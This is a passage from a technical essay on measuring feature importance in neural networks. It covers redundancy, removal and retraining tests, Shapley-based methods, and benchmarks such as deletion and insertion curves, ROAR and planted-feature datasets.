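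Takenaga and colleagues at Hitachi tested their method on networks that recognised printed or handwritten digits from 12 features. They trained the networks on 20 examples of each digit and tested them on about 7,500 examples. For each digit, they held the other features at their averages for that digit, moved one feature through its range, and compared the output for the correct digit with the strongest of the other nine outputs. If the two crossed, the feature could change the network's answer, so they marked it as useful for that digit. Otherwise they marked it as redundant. They deleted the features that were redundant for almost all digits, retrained the network and repeated the procedure.

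They applied it to two networks with six hidden units each. The network with starting weights between 0 and 0.5 lost features 4, 7, 10 and 12, and the one with starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5 lost features 2, 4, 10 and 12. Both kept eight features, and their error rates fell.

One network could do without feature 7 but kept feature 2, and the other did the reverse. Perhaps the two features overlap and a network needs only one of them. Takenaga and colleagues do not report a network without both, which would have tested this. With only two networks, the difference could also be due to chance in training. Either way, a feature that is redundant in one network may not be redundant in another trained for the same task.

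Their test also makes features look redundant rather easily. When every other feature is set to its average for the digit, those features already clearly indicate the right answer, as x2 does in the capped sum. A feature also counts as redundant if changing it lowers the correct output from 0.95 to 0.55, as long as no other output rises above 0.5. The test shows that the network can give the right answer without the feature's usual value when everything else is typical. This is useful for designing a smaller network but less informative about what the present one relies on.

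Takenaga and colleagues wrote that there were no known methods for choosing a network's inputs. Mozer and Smolensky had already removed inputs based on their relevance, but Takenaga and colleagues do not cite them, so this looks like another case of independent invention.

### Retraining after each removal

In the train problem that Mozer and Smolensky studied, either of two non-overlapping pairs of features is enough to tell the trains apart, and trimming with retraining reduced the seven features to one of these pairs. If they had dropped each feature on its own, retrained, and put it back before dropping the next, all seven would have looked unnecessary, although no network can tell the trains apart without any features.

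Trimming avoids this because removed features stay out. Once a feature from one pair is removed, the other pair becomes indispensable, and recalculating relevance can reveal that. Other trimming procedures that Mozer and Smolensky tried left a sufficient pair in only 50% to 90% of runs.

They were somewhat surprised by how easily networks recovered from losing a unit, and wrote that there generally seemed to be an easy path from a solution with many units to one with fewer. This helps when the goal is a smaller network, but it also means that full recovery after retraining is poor evidence that the original network did not use the unit.

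Simulations by Raskutti and colleagues show that refitting a model without a feature can give very different importance scores from analyzing a fixed function. One of their artificial data sets had six relevant features in three closely correlated pairs, along with 12 noise features. The outcome depended on the average of each pair. When they dropped one feature at a time and refitted a model, all six relevant features received low scores, and estimation error gave the noise features scores of a similar size. When they applied shuffling and Integrated Gradients to the true function, without refitting, both methods gave the correlated features high scores. Both the low and the high scores for these features are correct, because the true function uses both members of a pair, but a refitted model can use either one in place of the other.

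### One finding with two typical effects

An input's effect can also vary between examples because it depends on the other inputs. In 1994, Baxt used this to explain why the effects of some clinical variables on the heart-attack network clustered around two values.

Redundancy could produce such a pattern. If the network computed the sum of two findings, capped at 1, removing the first would lower the output by 1 in patients with only that finding and by 0 in patients with both. A reversal of meaning could also produce it. If the network computed the exclusive-or of the findings, removing the first would lower the output by 1 in patients without the second and raise it by 1 in patients with it. Baxt's explanation covers both cases. The positions of the clusters would help distinguish them, since redundancy puts one cluster near zero and a reversal puts the clusters on opposite sides of zero.

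To check for interactions, the analyst can remove one finding and compare its scores in patients with and without the other, rather than removing both at once. This requires no extra runs, but it does require patients who have one finding without the other. If the two findings always occur together, only an artificial input can separate them.

### Removing groups, pairs and all subsets

The obvious remedy for the capped sum is to remove several inputs at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

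| Combinations to remove | 20 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature | 20 | 1,000 |
| Every pair | 190 | 499,500 |
| Every triple | 1,140 | 166,167,000 |
| Every subset | 1,048,576 | about 10^301 |

Removing inputs in pairs does not always reveal redundancy. The function min(1, x1 + x2 + x3) equals 1 at (1, 1, 1), and it still equals 1 after any two inputs are removed by setting them to 0. In general, if each of k inputs is sufficient for the output, the output does not change until all k are removed.

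Testing a few groups chosen in advance, such as all the blood tests or all the sentences in a paragraph, takes only one run per group. If removing a group changes the output, the network relies on at least one of its members, because removing them one after another must change the output at some step. The group score does not identify which member, and testing each half of the group separately can fail to find it, since both halves score zero for the capped sum. A group score of zero does not show that the network ignores the group, as exclusive-or demonstrates. Removing larger groups also produces inputs less like the training data, which makes the size of a change harder to interpret.

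If a network's inputs are all binary, testing every subset shows whether the network relies on a feature. Starting from an example in which every input is 1, setting each subset to 0 in turn produces every possible input, which takes about a million runs for 20 inputs. Testing every subset is not enough for continuous features, because each run uses only a feature's actual value or its baseline. For example, the function 4·x·(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but reaches 1 halfway between them, so a test that uses only those two values would miss its dependence on x.

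Kang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by assuming that only a few groups of inputs matter. They approximate the model's output as a weighted sum of terms, one for each group. A term is 1 if an even number of the group's inputs are present and −1 if an odd number are. If most of the weights are close to zero, they can find the rest from a carefully chosen set of masks, using a technique borrowed from error-correcting codes. With their settings, 1,000 inputs would need roughly 38,000 runs if the logarithm in their formula is base 2. They report that earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs.

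Kang and colleagues tested the approximation by using it to predict a language model's output under 10,000 random masks for each example. On long texts, its predictions were up to 20% better than those of methods that score each word or sentence separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the highest-ranked three-sentence interaction consisted of the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But a random mask removes about half of the words or sentences, so good predictions on this test don't guarantee good predictions for small changes to the complete text. Kang and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when many groups of words or sentences matter.

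*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to a language model are needed to approximate the effect of removing each passage from its context, with a guarantee that covers all the passages at once. The approximation saves computation but does not solve the problem of redundancy. If two passages both contain the answer, their true single-removal scores may both be near zero, and accurate approximations would be too.

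The problem extends beyond input features. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how much each language-model agent contributes to a team's result. When every agent has an identical clone, the single-removal scores collapse because the clone covers the removed agent's work. In another case, the reference scores for three roles were 3, 11 and 0, while removing one role at a time gave 0, 8 and 0. If the reference scores are Shapley values, the numbers fit a team that achieves 6 with the first role alone, 14 with the second alone and 14 with both. In such a team, removing the first role changes nothing because the second already does all the useful work the first could do.

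### Which copy gets the credit

Even a complete search does not settle how to divide credit between inputs that carry the same information, and recent papers disagree about this. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) considers a context in which statement A leads to a left turn and statement B repeats A. It argues that A should get the credit and B almost none, because crediting both would suggest that several sources had agreed. *MCIR* (2026) proposes a score that gives no extra credit to exact duplicates. Which copy keeps its score depends on which other features the analyst compares each one with, and the score cannot distinguish an original from its duplicate.

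*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes the opposite position, that features carrying essentially the same information should have interchangeable scores. When two dependent features share a signal, the method in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) likewise gives each of them some credit for it.

Neither splitting credit equally between duplicated inputs nor giving it all to one of them always reflects how a trained network uses its inputs. If x1 and x2 are identical in the data, the functions x2 and ½·x1 + ½·x2 fit equally well. The first ignores x1, so equal credit would be wrong. The second uses both inputs equally, so giving either one no credit would be wrong. A rule based only on how similar the inputs are cannot distinguish these functions. It may still suit a reader who wants to know how many independent sources support an answer, since that depends on the sources.

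Papers add to the confusion by defining "redundant" differently. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) calls a feature redundant if changing it never changes the output, whatever the input, which is what the four-step argument was meant to establish. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) calls a feature redundant if it adds nothing once all the others are available. In the function ½·x1 + ½·x2, with x2 a copy of x1, both features are redundant only in Zheng and Raskutti's sense.

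Zheng and Raskutti use a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and x3 influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 at each step. x3 alone can predict the outcome as well as all three inputs together, so x1 and x2 are redundant. Their Shapley values are still 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for x3, because each improves the prediction when x3 is absent. Zheng and Raskutti therefore replace the average of an input's contributions over all orders with the minimum contribution, which gives 0, 0 and 1 for x1, x2 and x3.

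The minimum identifies redundant features if a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The exclusive-or of two coin flips violates this condition, since each flip is useless alone but determines the result once the other is known. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, the minimum was zero for every feature in both data sets that consisted entirely of interactions.

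The method has a different limit when features are duplicated. When the condition holds, a feature's minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to all the others combined, so two exact copies both score zero. Zheng and Raskutti note that judging features one by one finds the smallest sufficient set only under assumptions that make that set unique. The train problem has two such sets, each a pair of features, and the method would select no features there. Searching every subset would find both pairs but would not show which, if either, the original network had relied on.

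*TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, includes an artificial test in which two features are equally noisy copies of one signal and six others are noise. It avoids the question of how to split credit between the copies by comparing the total credit each method gives the pair with the loss in performance from removing both. When the copies were highly correlated, the paper's own method, based on Shapley values, gave the pair approximately the right total.

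It also deleted values from real data in each method's order of importance. On weather measurements from Jena, which are highly redundant, deleting in its own method's order made performance worse than masking everything, while the damage from the single-removal order levelled off. On a data set with one dominant feature and little redundancy, the methods nearly tied. Single removal is therefore a reasonable first test when the inputs are known to overlap little. A correlation table alone cannot show that they do, because a network can also make statistically independent inputs substitutes for each other, as the capped sum does.

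## Tests of importance scores against known answers

The capped sum and exclusive-or show that a score can fail, but not how often scores fail on networks that people train in practice. Measuring that requires a right answer to compare scores against, and there usually isn't one for a trained network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what was important to a model, we would not need to estimate it. Researchers have therefore used several substitutes for a right answer.

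| Test | What counts as the right answer |
|---|---|
| Comparison on real data | Nothing; researchers judge how stable and useful the scores are |
| Simulated data | The rule that generated the data |
| Added noise feature | Useful features should score higher than noise |
| Deletion and insertion curves | The trained network's output as features disappear or return |
| Removal with retraining | The accuracy of new networks trained without the features |
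| Planted features | The place where the experimenter put the informative pattern |

In this table, the correct answer comes from the trained network itself only for deletion and insertion curves. For the other tests, it comes from the data or from different networks. Saliency maps have been checked by randomising the network's weights, which shows whether a map depends on the network but gives no correct answer to compare it with.

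### Seven methods on trout data

*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods on a real problem from ecology. The networks predicted the density of brown trout redds, the nests that trout dig in gravel, from habitat characteristics.

| Method | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivatives | The gradient for each feature | Most useful, with the most complete results |
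| Profile | Sweeps one feature and holds the others fixed | Second, because it also gives a curve |
| Perturb | Adds noise to one feature | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Weights | Combines the sizes of the connection weights | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Improved stepwise a | Deletes a feature's weights from the trained network | Contributions not distinct enough |
| Improved stepwise b | Sets a feature to its mean in the trained network | Exactly the same result as version a |
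| Classical stepwise | Adds or eliminates features and records the error | Poorest |

The two improved stepwise methods are removal scores. Deleting a feature's weights has the same effect as setting the feature to zero, so versions a and b would give the same scores if Gevrey and colleagues had centred the features on zero before training.

Without known answers, the three authors could judge only how complete, distinct and stable the results were. Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, since ranking the features alphabetically would be perfectly stable. The two winning methods also came from two of the authors, Dimopoulos and Lek. Their verdict may still be right, but the trout data can't be used to check it independently.

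De Oña and Garrido (2014) later reached a different conclusion about which methods are stable. In *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, they used 858 survey responses in which bus passengers in Granada rated 12 aspects of the service. They trained 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights. With partial derivatives, the relative importance of each of the 12 features ranged from 0% to 100% across the networks. The results of the profile and noise methods varied less. For instance, bus frequency always had a relative importance above 70% with the profile method and above 55% with the noise method.

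Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, since networks with different starting weights can rely on different features. When De Oña and Garrido averaged each method's scores over the 50 networks, the methods gave similar rankings. The averages are a better guide to what passengers care about than a single network's scores, but they may not describe any one of the 50 networks.

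### Simulated data and scores based on weights

Olden and colleagues objected that the trout comparison could not show how accurate any method was, because nobody knew the true importance of the habitat variables. They generated data from numerical relationships they had chosen, drew repeated random samples, and compared each method's ranking with the true one. They tested the seven methods and an eighth, called connection weights, which Olden and a colleague had proposed in 2002.

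The connection weights method was clearly the most accurate, with an average similarity of 0.92 between its rankings and the true rankings, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only method that consistently ranked every variable correctly. The others identified only the first few variables or none. Garson's algorithm, the weight-based method from the trout study and then the most widely used in ecology, performed worst.

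Both of these methods use only the weights. Let wik be the weight from feature i to hidden unit k, and vk the weight from that unit to the output. The connection-weight score is

Ci = Σk wik · vk

Garson's algorithm ignores signs. For each hidden unit, it calculates the share of the total that belongs to each feature, then adds the shares:

Gi = Σk |wik · vk| / (|w1k · vk| + … + |wdk · vk|)

Dividing by the sum over all features turns these into percentages. For the three-feature network used earlier, the results are as follows.

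| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Garson's algorithm | 33% | 42% | 25% |

As in the first calculation with this network's weights, x2 ranks last when the signs are counted and first when they are ignored. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* objects to Garson's algorithm for ignoring the signs. Another weakness is that vk cancels, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. If the weight from h2 to the output were 0.001 instead of 2, Garson's algorithm would still give x3 25%, although x3 affects the output only through h2.

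Connection weights has the opposite weakness. In a network with a linear output, its score is the gradient the network would have if every activation function had a slope of 1. It therefore does well when the hidden units work in the straight part of their range, but it can miss a curved relationship completely. Consider two functions:

max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2)

max(0, x1) + max(0, −x1)

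The first function equals 2·x1 when x1 is larger than |x2|. The connection weights method correctly gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 0, while Garson's algorithm assigns each feature half the importance. The second function is |x1|. The connection weights method gives x1 a score of 1 − 1 = 0, although the output depends only on x1, and Garson's algorithm gives it 100%.

The method that performs best in a simulation can depend on which relationships the experimenter simulates. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of earlier comparisons and ran a new simulation, in which Garson's algorithm outperformed connection weights in every sample. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, randomised one input at a time and measured the loss of predictive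 ability. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, this gradient-free method ranked the inputs correctly and performed at least as well as connection weights.

Olden and colleagues, Kemp and colleagues, and Montaño and Palmer were all testing their own proposals. In *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, Montaño and Palmer (2003) found that their new method generally described the effects of inputs best. Fischer's result is more persuasive in this respect because Garson's algorithm was not his own proposal.

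A more basic problem with using the rule behind the data as the truth is that a network may have learned something else. Suppose the true order of importance is x1, x2, x3, but a network relies most on x2, then x1, then x3. A method that describes this network perfectly has a rank correlation of only 0.5 with the true order. For a simple rule with independent features, correlating each feature with the outcome in the data could give a perfect rank correlation without examining the network. The synthetic tests by Andersson and colleagues have the same limitation.

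This explains at most part of Olden and colleagues' result. A score computed from the weights could hardly have matched the simulated rules so well unless the networks had learned them at least roughly. The other methods' weak results are therefore evidence that they are poor at recovering such rules, but weaker evidence that they are poor at finding what a particular network relies on.

*Comparison of recent methods for inference of variable influence in neural networks* (Papadokonstantakis, Lygeros and Jacobsson, 2006) compared sequential zeroing of weights, which Jacobsson had helped to develop, with a weight-based measure, a measure from information theory and automatic relevance determination. Automatic relevance determination is a Bayesian method that estimates during training how strongly to shrink each input's weights. The comparison used artificial and real data sets that varied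 in size, complexity and noise.

Zeroing and the weight-based measure generally agreed with each other and disagreed with the Bayesian method, even on larger data sets, though the networks were similarly accurate. The information-theoretic measure gave results similar to zeroing, but they got worse faster as the number of variables grew. The Bayesian method may have disagreed because it produces a different network, in which case both rankings could be right.

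### How much of a score is chance

Baxt and White's bootstrap intervals for the heart-attack network address a different uncertainty, which is how much a score might change with another sample of patients. A narrow interval can still be a poor guide to the effect in individual patients. In the earlier example of a finding with effects of 0.05 and 0.45, a sample of 706 patients would give a standard error of 0.2/√706, or about 0.0075. For a fixed network, the 95% interval would then run from about 0.235 to 0.265, which includes neither effect.

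Steppe dealt with variation between trained networks by turning Belue and Bauer's comparison with a noise feature into a formal test:

1. Add a feature made of random numbers to the data and train a network.
2. Calculate the gradient score of every feature, including the noise.
3. Repeat this at least ten times with new starting weights and a new division of the data.
4. For each real feature, subtract the noise score from the feature's score in each network. Divide the average difference by its standard error.
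5. Keep the feature if the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of features tested, which limits the chance of keeping any useless feature by accident.

She tried this on an exclusive-or problem with two real features and five noise features, one of which served as the yardstick. Averaged across 30 networks, the real features scored 2.06 and 2.15, and the yardstick scored 0.14. The test statistics for the real features were 31.3 and 44.1, far above the threshold of 2.756. Those for the other four noise features ranged from −1.57 to 0.58, so none of the four passed the test.

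Steppe also used data from 281 firings of armour-piercing projectiles, where the network had to predict whether a projectile had functioned completely. Impact angle, panel thickness and velocity all passed. Projectile mass failed, scoring 0.150 against 0.151 for the yardstick. The average error on held-out firings rose substantially only when she went on to remove velocity.

The noise feature is known to carry no information about the outcome, but its score was clearly above zero, so the networks responded to it. A feature that fails the test can probably be dropped, but the networks may still rely on it a little.

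In both demonstrations, all the networks learned from the same data set. If a useless feature happened to correlate with the outcome in that data set, most of the networks would probably use it, and training more of them would make the feature look more significant. Training each network on a new sample of the data, as in a bootstrap, would guard against this.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Later tests of attribution methods for images usually start from the trained network. In the deletion test, the analyst removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. In the insertion test, the analyst starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. The average probability over all steps,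 called the area under the curve, summarises each test.

The best ranking can differ between the two tests, as it does for the three-feature network. At (1, 1, 1), with zero as the baseline, the best order for deletion is x3, x1, x2, and the best order for insertion is x1, x3, x2.

| Order, most important first | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
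| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 2, 3 | 1.67 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

The removal scores were 1, 1 and 2, which give the first order if x1 is placed ahead of x2 to break their tie. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the second order. Removal does better than the other two methods on the deletion test and worse on the insertion test, because deletion begins from the complete input, where removal scores are measured, and insertion begins from the baseline. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a study by Nielsen and colleagues in which methods that did well on one test did poorly on the other.

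A test that removes features naturally favours scores that come from removing features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes this point about Value Zeroing, a method for language models that measures how zeroing features changes the prediction. The paper argues that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in a deletion or insertion test that measures changes in probability, but that its advantage may shrink if the test records only whether the predicted class changes.

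The term "upper bound" is too strong when features interact. Ranking features by removal score guarantees the largest drop at the first deletion if the scores and the test use the same baseline, but it guarantees nothing about later deletions. For the capped sum of three inputs at (1, 1, 1), all the removal scores are zero, so they give no ranking. This fits Ancona and colleagues' finding that removal loses its advantage as more features are removed together.

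Despite this circularity, deletion curves can show that a ranking misses influential pixels, because they correctly describe how the network responds to that sequence of altered images. But a test that repeats a method's own calculation isn't independent evidence for that method, and both can be wrong in the same way if the altered images are unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Removing features and retraining

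Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to deal with the unfamiliar images:

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version and measure their accuracy on the matching test images.
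4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing pixels at random.

The new networks are trained on the altered images, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information, not that the images were unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs and trained five ResNet-50 networks for each version of the data, or 450 per collection, not counting the controls.

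The original network's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.68%. Removing 90% of the pixels at random reduced it to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed largely because the images were unfamiliar to it.

Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did much better. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other uses their variance. All 18 methods tested were built from gradients or modified gradients, so the experiment did not test removal scores.

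Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the scores describe the original network, not the retrained ones. They argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or the remaining pixels may carry the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the data set.

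Their own artificial example shows how much this matters. They generated 16 features as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where z determines the correct answer, η is a disturbance shared by all the features, and ε is noise. The entries of a are nonzero for only four features, so only those four contain z. Hooker and colleagues took a ranking that put the other 12 features first as the worst possible one. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12. With retraining, it did not fall until the four informative features began to go. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

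But the original model did rely on the 12 features. They contain the disturbance η, so the model can use them to subtract it from the other four. If ε is independent for each feature, the least-squares weight on each of the 12 is proportional to

−di · (a·d) / (d·d + 0.01)

which is almost never zero. Removing these features leaves part of the disturbance in the sum, and the model really does lose accuracy. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone. Retraining gives the right answer about which features the task needs, while the test without retraining gives the right answer about which features this model uses.

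ROAR also seems to favour maps with smooth, blurry regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients and two other methods did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods with smooth maps did best, and the paper's own method matched them once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in ROAR and in a related test.

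Redundancy between neighbouring pixels probably accounts for part of this bias. If a map selects scattered pixels for removal, their neighbours remain, and a new network can use those instead. A smooth map selects whole regions, including the substitutes, so it may score well even if the original network relied on only a few pixels in each region.

### Methods trained to pass the test

A method can also optimise the curves directly. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched for masks that retained only part of the image while keeping an image classifier's output for the predicted class as high as possible. The resulting rankings had the highest insertion scores of the methods they compared, but the maps were fragmented and noisy. The optimisation could even produce the target class from an entirely black image.

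They then checked whether these scores depended on the same internal features as the original prediction. For each image, they zeroed channels (groups of units) near the end of the network until the probability of the predicted class fell below half its original value. They reran the insertion test with those channels still set to zero, and the insertion score kept about 79% to 82% of its value. The retained pixels were producing the right class largely through channels that the original prediction had not depended on.

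This is good evidence that a high insertion score can come from the altered images rather than from how the network handled the original. However, the check is itself a removal test, and redundant channels could complicate it. Zhang and McMillan also developed a version that stops the optimisation from moving the internal values further from those for the original image. This version greatly reduced the problem while keeping the insertion scores high.

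In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce rankings that do well on the curves. It scores every pixel from the internal values of the network under study. During training, they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-scoring pixels, and replace the rest with black, a blurred copy or random noise. They then adjust the second network to raise the probability of the original class. Averaged over all values of k, this probability is the area under the insertion curve.

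Møller and colleagues tested the Ra-NEM method on four image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher scores are better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE, which masks random parts of the image | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 |
| Plain gradient maps | 0.294 |

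Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers and fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Since it was trained on almost the same measure, its high average mainly shows that the training worked. Its fifth place is more surprising. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because, once trained, it predicts a ranking for a new image without testing that ranking on the image.

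Ra-NEM's score also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On one classifier it scored 0.466 with black pixels and 0.261 with blurring, though it beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with both. In another test, blacking out pixels in Ra-NEM's ranked order changed ResNet-50's answer after 16.8% of the pixels on average, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This result is useful for finding a small set of influential pixels, but it comes from another removal test. Ra-NEM also passed a weight-randomisation test.

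The paper's ResNet-50 comparison may exaggerate Ra-NEM's lead. It reports scores of 0.607 for Ra-NEM, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for plain gradients. The last two scores are identical to those methods' averages over all four classifiers, so they may not be for ResNet-50.

The mathematical argument for Ra-NEM assumes that the best set of k pixels is always contained in the best set of k + 1. This fails for max(x1, 2·min(x2, x3)) at (1, 1, 1). The best single feature is x1, which gives an output of 1, but the best pair is x2 and x3, which gives 2. No ranking can put x1 first and also have x2 and x3 as its top two. Møller and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic for many models but argue that the method is still reasonable without it.

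They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had optimised these curves directly before. But Zhang and McMillan had already done so for insertion, and *Learn to Rank* (April 2026) had trained an attribution method on a differentiable version of both tests. As more methods train on the curves, high scores on them will become less informative.

### Planted features

Other current benchmarks return to the approach of Olden and colleagues, using data in which the experimenter knows where the information is. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that generates time series by adding a short pattern, different for each class, to a background signal, records the pattern's location, and measures how much of the attribution falls there. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) similarly places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books.

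A network may use the background of an ordinary bird photograph, so a map that highlights the background could be right. The *Waldo* backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the paper counts any attribution to them as an error. This assumes that the network uses the shapes, which the paper calls reasonable.

That assumption is plausible for an accurate network, but it can fail in two ways. A network can respond to a background that carries no information, as Steppe's networks responded to noise. It may also use only part of the shape, such as one corner of a triangle. A correct map would then highlight only that corner, and would score poorly on a test that treats the whole triangle as the right answer. Running the network on the same shape with different backgrounds, and on partly covered shapes, would check for both problems.

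For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generated data sets of 5,000 examples with 20 features, of which five or six were informative, and trained a network on each data set. It evaluated the attributions only on test examples that the network classified correctly, between about 840 and 921 out of 1,000. This excludes the clearest failures of learning, but a network can still classify an example correctly using the wrong features.

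The benchmark also assigned each informative feature a reference score for its importance. For the linear data, this was the size of the true weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which equals the size of the removal score with the mean as baseline. For the nonlinear data, it was gradient times input, calculated from the function that generated the data. Using gradient times input as the reference favours related methods, including the paper's own, and penalises removal scores where the function curves, as x1² did in the earlier comparison.

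*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (September 2026) criticises several existing benchmarks for tabular data because they define the ground truth independently of the model. According to the paper, the alternatives work only with particular explanation methods or in particular settings.

When researchers write a network's weights by hand, they know what function it computes. They can then catch a method that assigns importance to a feature that has no effect, or that wrongly predicts the result of a particular change. But they still have to choose which question the importance scores should answer, as the conflicting rankings for the three-feature network showed.
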